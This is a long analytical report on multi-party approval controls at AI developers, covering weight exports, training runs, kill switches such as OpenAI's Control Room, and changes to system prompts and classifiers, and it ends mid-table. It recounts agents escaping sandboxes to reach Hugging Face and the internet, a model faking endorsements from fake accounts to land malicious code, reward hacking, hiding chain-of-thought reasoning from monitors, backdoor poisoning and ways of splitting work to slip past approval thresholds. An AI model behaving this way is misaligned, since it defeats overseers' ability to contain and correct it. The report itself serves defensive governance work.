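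Anthropic called its egress controls "preliminary" in 2025. It expected to lower the limits over time until a thief could hardly finish copying the weights before someone noticed, and it thought it might eventually have to move weights to networks with no outside connection. It also said that setting the limits had helped by forcing it to learn how data was leaving its systems.

### Copies between clusters

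Copying weights between clusters adds little risk if both are behind the same security boundary and have the same protections. The developer should log these copies and delete unused ones, but requiring a second person's approval would add almost no security. If the destination cluster has a higher egress limit, more administrators or a different owner, the copy is effectively an export and needs approval. Software can compare the clusters automatically, so engineers don't have to classify their own copies.

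Thiergart and colleagues propose stricter rules. In their draft, each weight enclave occupies a single facility, no network directly connects two enclaves, and any transfer too large for the cap travels on encrypted physical media. They admit that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. They speculate that training updates could be delivered daily on physical media. Approvers could easily handle one delivery a day, but whether training would work with that delay is an open question.

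AI agents make it more important to log internal copies. On 16 October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents with highly capable agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they advise operators to pay particular attention to channels through which someone could copy weights, and to preserve weights as far as an investigation requires. An investigator may need such a copy within minutes, so a developer should let her make it without a second person's approval as long as it stays inside the boundary.

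### Cloud partners and their staff

A developer that rents computing power has to put its weights on machines that another company owns. The developer's approval rule covers the decision to send the weights, but after that, a technician at the other company can access the machines without filing a request with the developer.

Anthropic requires partners to have equivalent controls, including multi-party code review, protection against insiders and access approval for model deployments. Habryka argued on LessWrong that this still left a gap, because Anthropic promises protection against corporate espionage teams in its standard, while executives at Amazon, Google and Microsoft could arrange physical access to the machines that run Claude. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections apply to cloud environments as they do to any other.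 Anthropic also replied that theft by a partner with executive backing is outside the policy's scope, because the policy excludes sophisticated insiders.

Much of the argument was then about what "insider" meant. Habryka and the people he had asked took it to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that the wider meaning covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while readers of the policy would expect 50 to 100. His opponent doubted that thousands of people at partners had authorised access to weights, but couldn't explain why the policy referred to access to "systems that process model weights". The distinction between access to weights and access to those systems matters for an approval rule, because a list of people authorised to read the weights leaves out a technician who can open the server rack.

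Both sides thought such a theft unlikely. During the argument, Habryka guessed that there was about a 6% chance that one of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. That is six times the yearly chance in the invented export case. Even if he is right, the higher p doesn't strengthen the case for the developer's own approval rule, because the rule would stop none of these attempts, which makes d zero in the inequality.

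The developer should have a second person approve each new pairing of model and partner, and let software approve routine copies within that pairing. It should also require the partner to enforce its own two-person rule for physical and administrative access to the machines that hold the weights. The developer should be able to inspect how that rule is enforced, because a contractual promise alone is weaker protection.

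### Outside evaluators

Evaluators are outside organisations that test a model for dangerous abilities or check a developer's safeguards. Many of them don't need the weights. RUSI (2026), a Royal United Services Institute report on secure outside access, distinguishes the model (the trained network and its weights) from the system a company builds around it. An evaluator who wants to know whether the finished system refuses dangerous requests can test it through an interface.

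Other evaluations require more access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire deep access to models and systems inside its labs. Assessors may get checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the evaluation. Goodfire's researchers will work at OpenAI and analyse models during training, which is hard to do through an ordinary interface.

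Having evaluators work where the weights are stored is much safer than sending them a copy. They can then follow the same procedure as staff, with approved, time-limited access and a limit on how much data can leave. The cases that still require sending a copy will be few enough for a second person to check each one, including the recipient's security and its deadline for deleting the file.

Requiring approval for evaluators' requests has a drawback that it doesn't have for employees' requests. The approver works for the company being evaluated and could delay or refuse a request because the results might be embarrassing. The developer should set a deadline for answering requests, let evaluators publish the number of refusals, and choose approvers from outside the team that built the model.

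Weight controls also cover only part of what an evaluator or employee can take away. In a report on protecting algorithmic insights (the techniques and know-how behind AI progress), RAND notes that weights can be centralised and secured, whereas these insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise. A second person who can block a file export still can't prevent someone from remembering how the developer trained the model.

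### Decryption keys

If the weights are encrypted, a thief who has the file still needs the key. Limits on outbound data can't protect the key because it is too small. A typical key has 256 bits, which a 10-megabit-per-second connection can send in about 26 microseconds. If encrypted copies are already outside the developer's systems, such as backups at another company, releasing the key amounts to exporting the model.

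Releases to people are rare and an approver can judge them, so each should require approval from two people. Splitting the key enforces this better than approval software does, because an administrator who disables the software still has only part of the key. The developer has to plan for custodians falling ill or resigning, for example by dividing the key among five custodians and requiring the parts held by any three.

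Servers also need the key, but people can't approve each of 260,000 loads a year. A chip can prove cryptographically which firmware it runs, and the system releases the key only if the chip and its program are on a permitted list. The second person approves changes to that list. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes research on hardware that would itself enforce custody of the weights. If that works, fewer people would need the key, and fewer requests would need approval.

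### Publishing weights

Some developers publish their weights, and no operation on weights is harder to reverse. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in a joint paper that anyone who holds the weights can alter or remove a model's safety behaviour (covered in Help Net Security, *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, 2026). Once the weights are published, the developer can no longer enforce its safeguards on every copy.

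A company's leadership decides whether to publish a model's weights, usually with many people involved. The upload may take one engineer only a few minutes, and this is the step that should require approval. The engineer might choose the wrong checkpoint, perhaps one without safety training, or accidentally make a private folder public. The approver should check that the file's digital fingerprint matches that of the model leadership agreed to release. A cryptographic signature on the published file then lets users make the same comparison, as Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend.

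A matching fingerprint proves that the file is the right one, but not that anyone tested the model well. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the evaluation approaches the paper proposes, and most met none. An approver who asks for test results before a release may therefore find few, which is a good reason to withhold approval.

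### Approvers who believe a false reason

The most serious objection to requiring approval for weight exports is that a clever requester can give a convincing reason. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) illustrates this with a fictional scenario. Marcus, a co-founder and the lead security engineer of an AI company, has become attached to its model and wants to keep a copy. He uses his administrator access to weaken one cloud machine so that large files can leave it without triggering an alarm. Two-party control prevents him from moving the weights there alone, so he requests a transfer for disaster recovery, and the model helps him write the justification. His colleague approves the request because he knows Marcus to be extremely careful and sees that the destination is approved company infrastructure. Marcus then sends the file to his own server.

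Nobody has shown that such a theft has happened. Levy and colleagues asked eight experts to rate this and four other invented scenarios. For four of the five, the median rating was "realistic" or "very realistic", but the experts disagreed widely about which carried the most risk. The survey is too small to show how often approvers would be fooled.

In this story, the colleague acted reasonably on what he saw. The crucial failure came weeks earlier, when one administrator could remove an egress limit alone. If that change had needed a second person's approval, Marcus would have had to explain why a disaster recovery machine should be able to send large files anywhere. Showing the approver an automatic check of the destination's current limits beside the request might also have exposed him.

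The choice of approver also matters. A colleague who trusts Marcus would find it hard to question him. The person in charge of disaster recovery would know whether the plan calls for a copy on that machine, and could refuse the request without accusing anyone of lying.

AI agents have already tried to fake agreement in the real world. In late July 2026, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. As Levy and colleagues recount, it submitted the code from one fake account, endorsed it from another, and sent emails pressing the project's maintainer to accept it. A bystander noticed, and the maintainer closed the request. Someone approving a weight export should therefore ignore endorsements in a chat or an email and check that the export is listed in a record the requester can't edit, such as the recovery plan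 or the signed agreement with an evaluator. If no such record exists, the approver should refuse, however senior the requester is.

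## Starting, changing and resuming large training runs

A training run creates the weights that export rules protect, and it can also do harm while it is running. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many tasks let the model run code or use other software. A large RL run can therefore run thousands of AI agents inside the developer's network before anyone knows how they will behave.

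Developers make four decisions about a large training run, and a single approval rule would be too strict for some of them and too lax for others.

| Decision | Who should have to agree |
|---|---|
| Starting a large run, or a run whose model can use tools | The requester and a person outside the team |
| Changing the data, grader, tools or network access | The requester and a person outside the team |
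| Stopping | Any one authorised person, or a monitoring system |
| Resuming after a safety stop | Two people, at least one from outside the team |

### What a second person could catch

An engineer might use the company's chips to train a model for a private business. A scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, can catch most of this by enforcing a quota for each project. A person needs to review a request only when it would exceed the quota, and can then ask the project's owner whether it is genuine.

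Costly errors include training on the wrong data and starting from an outdated checkpoint. The team already has a strong incentive to avoid these errors, and a short, small-scale trial will usually reveal them sooner than a colleague reviewing a form would. The approver can check that the trial took place.

A hidden purpose is much harder to find. Suppose someone adds 500 examples to a set of five million so that the model will misbehave whenever it sees a secret phrase. An approver who reads a random sample of 200 examples has about a 2% chance of seeing any of them. The approver would do better to check where each file came from and who last changed it, and to read the grader's code, which is often short. Even with these checks, approval is not a reliable defense against a skilled saboteur.

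Approval is most useful for checking that the run's containment is ready. Before the run starts, the approver can ask for and judge evidence that the agents have no route to the internet, that a monitoring system covers the run and that someone is on call to stop it. A security engineer is a better approver than another researcher because he doesn't need the results and so has less reason to overlook a gap.

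The chance of a containment failure is also easier to estimate than the chance of weight theft. OpenAI disclosed two serious failures in its research systems within three months in 2026. According to ITPro, California's attorney general alleges that the better-known of the two was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

### The Hugging Face incident and the first pause

In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation got around restrictions meant to keep them off the internet. They exploited weaknesses in shared research infrastructure, set up unauthorised communication channels and got into Hugging Face's systems, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. OpenAI's response covered training runs as well as evaluations.

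OpenAI first paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever a job could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored code execution in a more restricted form, then reviewed the jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume. For two weeks, it also stopped RL training on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). That run restarted on 28 August, after new safety and security requirements were in place. On 1 September, some smaller experimental runs were still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

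An approver reading the request for the July evaluation could not have spotted an unknown flaw in a shared service, but could have asked whether anyone would monitor the run. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced RL runs, and had not applied it to every job that used tools.

OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring and found that an alert to the security team would have come about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. Business Today reported that this was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The test probably overstates how well the new system works, since OpenAI built it with this incident in mind, but even a much slower alert would have left time to stop the agents.

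### Changes during a run

A long run changes many times after it starts, and most changes need no approval. If each chip fails once in five years on average, a run on 100,000 chips will lose about 55 a day. Software should restart the run from its last checkpoint without approval if the code, data and permissions have not changed. Engineers should also be free to adjust technical settings such as how strongly each example affects the model.

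Changing the grader can change what the model learns. Suppose the grader gives a high score when a program passes its tests, and an engineer then lets the model edit the test files. The model may learn to rewrite the tests instead of fixing the program, which AI researchers call reward hacking, and later checkpoints will have the same behavior. The engineer's change may be only one line long and made for a good reason.

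An equally small edit to the grader can weaken monitoring. Many monitoring systems read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. If the grader penalises suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to leave it out but continue the behaviour it described. OpenAI's training guidelines, published in September, include a safeguard against training on the chain of thought, according to the blogger thezvi's outline in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Requiring a second person to approve grader changes would help enforce that safeguard.

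The developer can separate these changes from routine ones by attaching to each approved run a short list of its data sources, grader version, tools and network permissions. Software compares the run with the list and sends an approval request only when an item changes. Approvers then see a few requests a week instead of 55 restarts a day.

### Why one person should be able to stop a run

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training used a faulty setting in the domain name system, which translates website names into network addresses, to reach the internet and query an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't. Staff were unsure whether they should stop it, and someone shut it down by hand about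 two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

A month before the September alert, OpenAI had said that it expected its safety, security and research teams to pause any activity that triggered a highest-priority alert unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If the September alert had that priority, the teams missed the deadline by about two hours.

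Detection was fast, and most of the delay came from uncertainty about what to do next. Requiring two people to agree to a stop would have made this worse. The reviewer needed to know that he could stop the run alone and that nobody would blame him if he was wrong.

Simple arithmetic supports different rules for stopping and resuming a run. Suppose two people on duty judge independently, and each has a 70% chance of recognising a real danger. If either can stop the run, the chance that it stops is 1 − 0.3², or 91%. If both must agree, the chance falls to 0.7², or 49%. Suppose also that each has a 20% chance of wrongly thinking that a stopped run is safe. If either can resume it, the chance of a wrong resumption is 1 − 0.8², or 36%. If both must agree, the chance is 0.2², or 4%.

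These figures assume that the two people judge independently. Colleagues on the same team see the same information and want the same results, so two of them would probably wrongly resume a run more often than 4% of the time. At least one approver should therefore come from another team.

### What a mistaken stop costs

OpenAI trained Astra, its flagship model at the time, on more than 100,000 specialised chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If a chip costs $3 an hour, a run on 100,000 chips costs $300,000 an hour, whether or not it makes progress. If a false alarm stops the run for two hours, the idle chips cost $600,000. If the run saves a checkpoint every half hour, it also loses about 15 minutes of work on average, which costs another $75,000 and brings the total to $675,000. For a run on 1,000 chips, the same interruption would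 cost $6,750.

If a real escape would cause $100 million in harm, stopping the large run is worthwhile when the alarm has more than about a 0.7% chance of being real. Even so, a false alarm every week would cost $35 million a year, so the developer should also try to shorten each interruption. If two approvers were always on call and could clear an obvious false alarm in 20 minutes, each mistaken stop would cost $175,000.

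Stopping all of a company's most advanced work costs far more. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported that OpenAI's halt after the September incident lasted 11 days and that training resumed on 1 October. At $300,000 an hour, 11 days of idle chips would cost $79 million. The real cost may have been much lower, because chips can do other work during a pause, but that work doesn't make up for the delay to the halted work. OpenAI has given no total. It said only that its earlier security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

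A malicious employee could abuse the power to stop runs, so a stop should always leave every checkpoint intact. The damage is limited if the system also logs who ordered the stop and two other people can resume the run. If the same person keeps stopping runs without a good reason, the developer can take the permission away.

### What resuming should require

The request to resume should explain what caused the stop, what has changed since and which checkpoint the run will start from. The choice of checkpoint matters because the model may have learned the unwanted behaviour hours before anyone noticed. In that case, restarting from the latest checkpoint brings the behaviour back even if engineers have closed the gap in the network.

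Stopping one run may not be enough. Developers use models to write training data and grade other models, so a misaligned model may already have influenced several other runs. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend making such uses easy to trace so that staff can undo the effects, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. An approver should ask for a list of the other runs in which the model was used.

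The person whose work the system stopped should not be able to clear the alarm alone. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for a different setting. It pauses a model's long working session and alerts the user, who can let the model continue if she thinks the alarm was false. That is reasonable for a session with few permissions, but it isn't multi-party approval, because the user and her agent are one party. A researcher who has waited three weeks for a result is also badly placed to judge whether her own run is dangerous.

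She could also avoid the rule by requesting a new run that copies the stopped run's settings and loads its last checkpoint. The rule for resuming should therefore cover any job that uses a checkpoint from a run stopped for safety reasons, whatever the job's name.

### Which runs should need approval

Computing power is the easiest trigger to apply because the developer knows before a run starts roughly how many arithmetic operations it will need, and the scheduler can measure them. Some laws use the same unit. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* depends on legal thresholds for computing power, unlike the company's older Preparedness Framework for handling the most serious risks.

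But computing power is a poor guide to containment risk. The July incident happened during an evaluation rather than a training run, so a limit on training operations would not have applied. A small RL run that gives a capable model internet access can be more dangerous than a huge run that only teaches a model to predict text.

A model's capabilities are a more direct measure of its danger, but the developer often learns of them too late. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches its highest threshold, "Critical", whether or not the company plans to release it. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, which was already in training, might have reached this level in cybersecurity. A rule that applied only to models known to be Critical therefore could not have covered the decision to start training Astra.

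Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have since proposed industry-wide capability thresholds based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that labs can't easily compare their scores and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The difficulty of comparing labs matters little to a developer that compares only its own models, but the missed gains matter more, because a model could learn to reason through a long attack and still get the same score.

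The use of tools or the internet is usually the best trigger for requiring approval. It appears in the run's settings before the start, software can detect it, and it helps the approver see what to check. Used alone, it would cover too many runs, since even a weak model with a calculator uses a tool. OpenAI's monitoring rules combine tool use with model capability. They cover every use of Astra with tools, as well as all RL training and evaluations that involve tools for models at least as capable as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

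A developer could use the same combination for approvals and add a limit on computing power to catch expensive mistakes and unauthorised projects. Since October, OpenAI has kept its most advanced models off the live internet during training. In a system like that, the approver mainly judges requests for exceptions.

### How thresholds invite splitting

Suppose a developer requires approval for any training run above 10²⁴ operations. A team that wants to avoid the wait can do ten runs of 9 × 10²³ operations each, starting each one from the last checkpoint of the one before. The result is a single model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, nine times the limit, without any approver having reviewed it.

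At 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, 10²⁴ operations take about 694,000 chip-hours, which cost about $2.1 million at $3 an hour. The ten runs would cost almost $19 million. A run on 100,000 chips would reach the limit in about seven hours, so the largest cluster may reach it in less than a day.

A cumulative budget for each project closes the gap. The system adds the operations a project has already used, U, to those the new run requires, R, and asks for approval if

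U + R > B

where B is the approved budget. With B at 10²⁴, the first run uses 90% of the budget and the second needs approval, because it would bring the total to 1.8 × 10²⁴. The approver can then agree to a larger budget for the whole project and doesn't have to read each request.

A team might open ten projects to stay under the budget for each one, so opening a project should also require approval, or the system should add up the training across each team's projects. The total should include only training since the last approval. If it included all the training that went into an existing model, even the smallest further training job on a large model would exceed the budget. Such jobs need a separate rule.

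People usually split runs to avoid a delay, because a run just under the limit can start today and a slightly larger one has to wait until next week. They are rarely trying to deceive anyone. A developer can check for splitting by plotting the sizes of recent runs. If many fall just below the limit, the limit is changing how people work without improving what approvers see.

A team could also avoid a trigger based on tool use by splitting the work. It could let agents use tools in a separate evaluation, save the transcripts and train on them in a run that uses no tools. The trigger therefore has to cover every job in which a capable model can act, including evaluations and the production of training data.

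### Who approves a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any of the most advanced RL runs continues. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it described full safety cases as something it was working towards and admitted that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

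Its guidelines come close to multi-party approval. Several senior leaders, including the research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the safety case, and each can veto the run, IT之家 reported. Research leaders would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews, which gives them a reason to take it seriously. But a research lead who wants the run is on the requester's side and shouldn't count as the second party. The head of safety is more independent. thezvi would ideally add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the vetoes aren't concentrated at one level of management.

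The veto is stronger than the arrangement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, in which an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The group cannot stop a run, because leadership, overseen by a board committee, can reject its recommendations.

Approvers may still agree too easily. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Reviewers would therefore have to rely on loose judgement under strong pressure to let the company continue, and companies could carry on dangerously with the reviewers' approval. He is writing mainly about outside auditors and model releases, but the pressure is probably greater inside a company, because the reviewers' own employer loses money while they deliberate.

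Westover's objection is strongest when the approver has to decide whether the model is trustworthy. It is weaker if the safety case for a run rests on narrower claims, such as that the agents can't reach the internet, that the monitor covers every action and that a stop has worked in a recent test. An approver can check each of these claims and refuse the run if one is false. But the approver can't rule out an undiscovered flaw, so developers also need a reliable way to stop the run.

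### Control Room

OpenAI introduced such a system, *Control Room*, in November 2026. A researcher's job gets a unique identifier, which it sends to the inference engine (the software that runs the model) each time it needs output from a model. The engine then checks whether the job still has permission. Every job in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026).

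A researcher or a monitoring system can order a stop. The engine then rejects the job's further requests, so OpenAI doesn't have to rely on the job to shut itself down. The job's own program may keep running, but it gets no more output from the model. The engine has far fewer routes to protect than research code, which many teams write and constantly change.

The stop takes effect within 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to remove the delay, which occurs because the system briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the number of requests. An agent that writes 100 tokens a second could produce another 3,500 in that time, but this risk is small compared with that from the two and a half hours that people took in September.

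If Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the engine rejects all requests until the service returns. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署"Control Room"控制系统* (2026) reported that at launch this applied to research on OpenAI's most advanced models, and that the company was extending it to other research. One fault could therefore idle many chips, which OpenAI evidently considers better than letting agents run with no way to stop them. OpenAI also checks continuously for models running outside the system, according to The Insider.

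| OpenAI's control | Type | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Senior leaders can each veto a run | Approval by several people | Whether software blocks a run that lacks their agreement |
| An agentic job needs an approved safety case | Automatic check for an earlier approval | Who approves it, and how many jobs can share one |
| The monitor stops a job | Automatic | How often this happens, and how often it is a mistake |
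| A researcher stops a job | One person's decision | Which researchers can stop other people's jobs |
| The engine refuses requests if Control Room fails | Automatic | Who can change or override the setting |
| A stopped job resumes | Unknown | Whether one person is enough |

The safety-case requirement shows how a developer can cover thousands of jobs without approving each one. If 5,000 jobs a year fell under 50 safety cases, approvers would read about one case a week. Software would have to check that each job stayed within its case. Otherwise, a researcher could attach a case approved for harmless tests to a job with very different tools.

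Automatic stops also have to be triggered by the right event. OpenAI's September guidelines propose pausing a run if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, which would not have helped on 20 September, when a person acknowledged the alert within minutes and the run continued. A better rule would pause the run unless someone shows that the alert is false. By November, OpenAI had gone further and said that work would stop automatically if monitoring detected that a model had reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

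Control Room, as OpenAI describes it, acts only on a model's output. An RL run stalls without that output because the model has to keep attempting tasks. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict existing text, doesn't need the model to act, so Control Room would probably not stop it. A developer needs a separate control in the scheduler for pretraining runs.

### Rules at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

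Much less is public about how Anthropic and Google DeepMind approve individual runs. The first edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared their policies with OpenAI's and found that all three companies set conditions for halting development if safeguards are insufficient and intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties. These conditions apply to the company as a whole and do not specify who must agree before an engineer launches a run.

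Anthropic's 2023 proposal for two-party control covered access to training systems, which is also different from approving a run. In August 2026, the company said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. It later delayed the pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any security incidents, InfoCom reported. The delay shows that Anthropic's leadership can hold back a large run, but it does not show whether one of its engineers could start or resume one alone.

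## Changing safety classifiers and system prompts

An engineer can change how a model behaves in minutes by editing the system prompt or a safety classifier's settings, while a large training run takes weeks. A new sentence in the prompt takes effect as soon as the servers load it. A classifier's threshold for blocking requests is a single number that applies to all traffic.

Edits to a system prompt can be tiny. In July 2025, xAI told its model Grok 4 not to search the web when users asked about its identity or preferences. Willison (2025), a software developer, noted that xAI later had to add three words, "even when asked". Prompts can also contain safety policy, which anyone who can edit the prompt can delete. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) lists system prompts among the company's safeguards because they instruct models to refuse certain requests.

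| Change | What can go wrong | Who should have to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the prompt's wording | Effects that nobody foresaw from reading it | A second person, unless the edit restores approved text |
| Moving a blocking threshold | More dangerous requests pass, or more legitimate ones fail | A second person to loosen it, one person to tighten it |
| Exempting a customer or internal team | A dishonest user or a thief gets unfiltered answers | A second person to grant or renew, one person to withdraw |
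| Replacing a classifier | The new one misses what the old one caught | A second person before the old one goes |
| Switching safeguards off for a test | The setting reaches customers, or a capable model acts unchecked | A second person for each series of tests |

### Grok in February and May 2025

In February 2025, users found a new line in the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". xAI reversed the change once users pointed it out. Babuschkin did not say how long the line had been live or mention any review that the employee had skipped.

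Babuschkin argued that the system had worked as it should, because xAI let users see the prompt and they had caught the problem. But they caught it only after the change was made, and only because some members of the public happened to look. The Decoder (2025) reported that he also called the change "obviously not in line with our values". If it was that obvious, a colleague asked to approve it beforehand would probably have rejected it within a minute.

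The second incident began at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Someone changed the prompt of the Grok account that answers posts on the social network X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* says the incident lasted several hours. xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reprinted, gives a start time but no end time.

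This time there was a review process. xAI said that someone had "circumvented" its code review for prompt changes, but not who or how. It made three promises:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change.
- It would add checks to ensure that employees couldn't modify the prompt without review.
- It would have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

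The second promise implies that employees could previously change the live prompt without review. xAI therefore had a review procedure but not multi-party approval in the strict sense. A developer can enforce approval by having its review system issue a cryptographic signature only after a second person agrees, and having its servers reject any prompt without that signature, including one that an employee copies directly onto them.

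### What xAI has done since

xAI did publish its prompts, but another failure followed within two months. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, an update to other code that feeds into the X bot brought back a set of old instructions. Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI's explanation, reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), says that the update was live for 16 hours. That takes it to about 3 p.m. the next day, although xAI had noticed the bad responses that morning. The bot therefore kept running for at least three hours after the company knew something was wrong. One person on duty should have been able to switch it off.

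Publishing the prompts did not expose this change beforehand. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison pointed out that one of the lines xAI blamed was missing from the history of its published prompts. He called for the public copy to update automatically whenever a new prompt went live. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) connected the posts with a different edit, which xAI had published over the 4 July weekend. That edit told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Outsiders can't tell how much each edit contributed to the posts.

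An approval rule limited to the prompt file would not have applied to the July update, because the engineer changed other code. The rule should cover the full text that the model receives. Software can assemble that text before each release, compare it with the approved version and hold the release if the two differ.

There is little later evidence on whether xAI kept publishing its system prompts. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency*, part of the non-profit's assessment of AI companies, found that xAI was still regularly releasing them. Of the eight developers it covered, only Anthropic also published prompts for its most advanced systems. In May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page on a third-party site that tracks code projects, showed that xAI had last changed its public collection six months earlier. The same page describes the collection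 as actively updated, so the page is weak evidence that xAI stopped publishing.

xAI's June 2026 framework mentions role-based permissions and regular access reviews. Its sections on safeguards and security don't say that a second person must approve a change to a prompt or filter. Nor did xAI return the company survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it kept its second promise, the one that mattered most for preventing a repeat.

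Even a well-enforced rule would not stop a company's leaders from ordering a change, since both the requester and the approver work for them. Platformer noted that people had long asked whether Musk or his lieutenants interfered with Grok's answers for political reasons. Babuschkin said Musk had no part in the February change. Publishing every prompt automatically would do more to settle such questions than adding another internal approver.

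### The GPT-4o reversal

Requiring approval for every prompt change could also prolong harm. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday, the company knew the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

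OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Even if each person used it only once a week, and their visits were spread evenly, that would be about 3 million people an hour. If the prompt change had waited ten hours for an approver to start work on Monday, about 30 million more people would have used ChatGPT without the fix. With an approver on call who answered in ten minutes, it would have been about half a million. Most of the delay from an approval rule in a case like this comes from having nobody available to approve. OpenAI hasn't said how many people agreed to the change that night, and several may well have.

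The launch itself went wrong despite review by many people. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked it. Another approver would have seen the same encouraging results. Requiring a second person's approval would have helped more at xAI in February, where one employee acted on a mistaken idea that nobody else had considered.

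OpenAI mostly blames further training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But Willison's *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, as saying that the model had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. The earlier prompt told the model to "adapt to the user's tone and preference". According to Fortune (2025), both versions of the prompt came from a hacker who claimed to have tricked the model into revealing them, so the exact wording is less certain than the dates. Both the training and the prompt may have contributed.

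### Why the direction of a change matters

A developer can require a second person's approval for changes like xAI's without delaying urgent repairs. A change that weakens a safeguard should wait for that approval. An engineer who tightens a safeguard, or restores a version the company has already approved, should be able to do so alone and immediately, with a colleague reviewing the change by the next working day.

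The rule treats tightening and loosening differently because most users affected by a wrongly tightened classifier can resend their requests once it is fixed, whereas a wrongly loosened one may let the model give someone dangerous instructions that nobody can take back. Thieves and malicious employees also usually want weaker safeguards, so the rule delays them more often than it delays an engineer responding to an emergency.

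The person requesting a change should not decide whether it counts as tightening or loosening safeguards. For a classifier, software can run a fixed set of past requests under the old and new settings. The change is a tightening only if the new settings still block every request that the old settings blocked. Otherwise, it at least partly reduces safeguards and should wait for approval.

### A threshold in numbers

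Suppose a classifier reads 100 million requests a day, of which 10,000 are dangerous. It gives each request a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for requests that look more dangerous, and the system blocks any request that scores at or above a threshold. Legitimate users have complained, so an engineer proposes raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8.

| Per day | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
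|---|---|---|
| Share of requests flagged | 0.20% | 0.05% |
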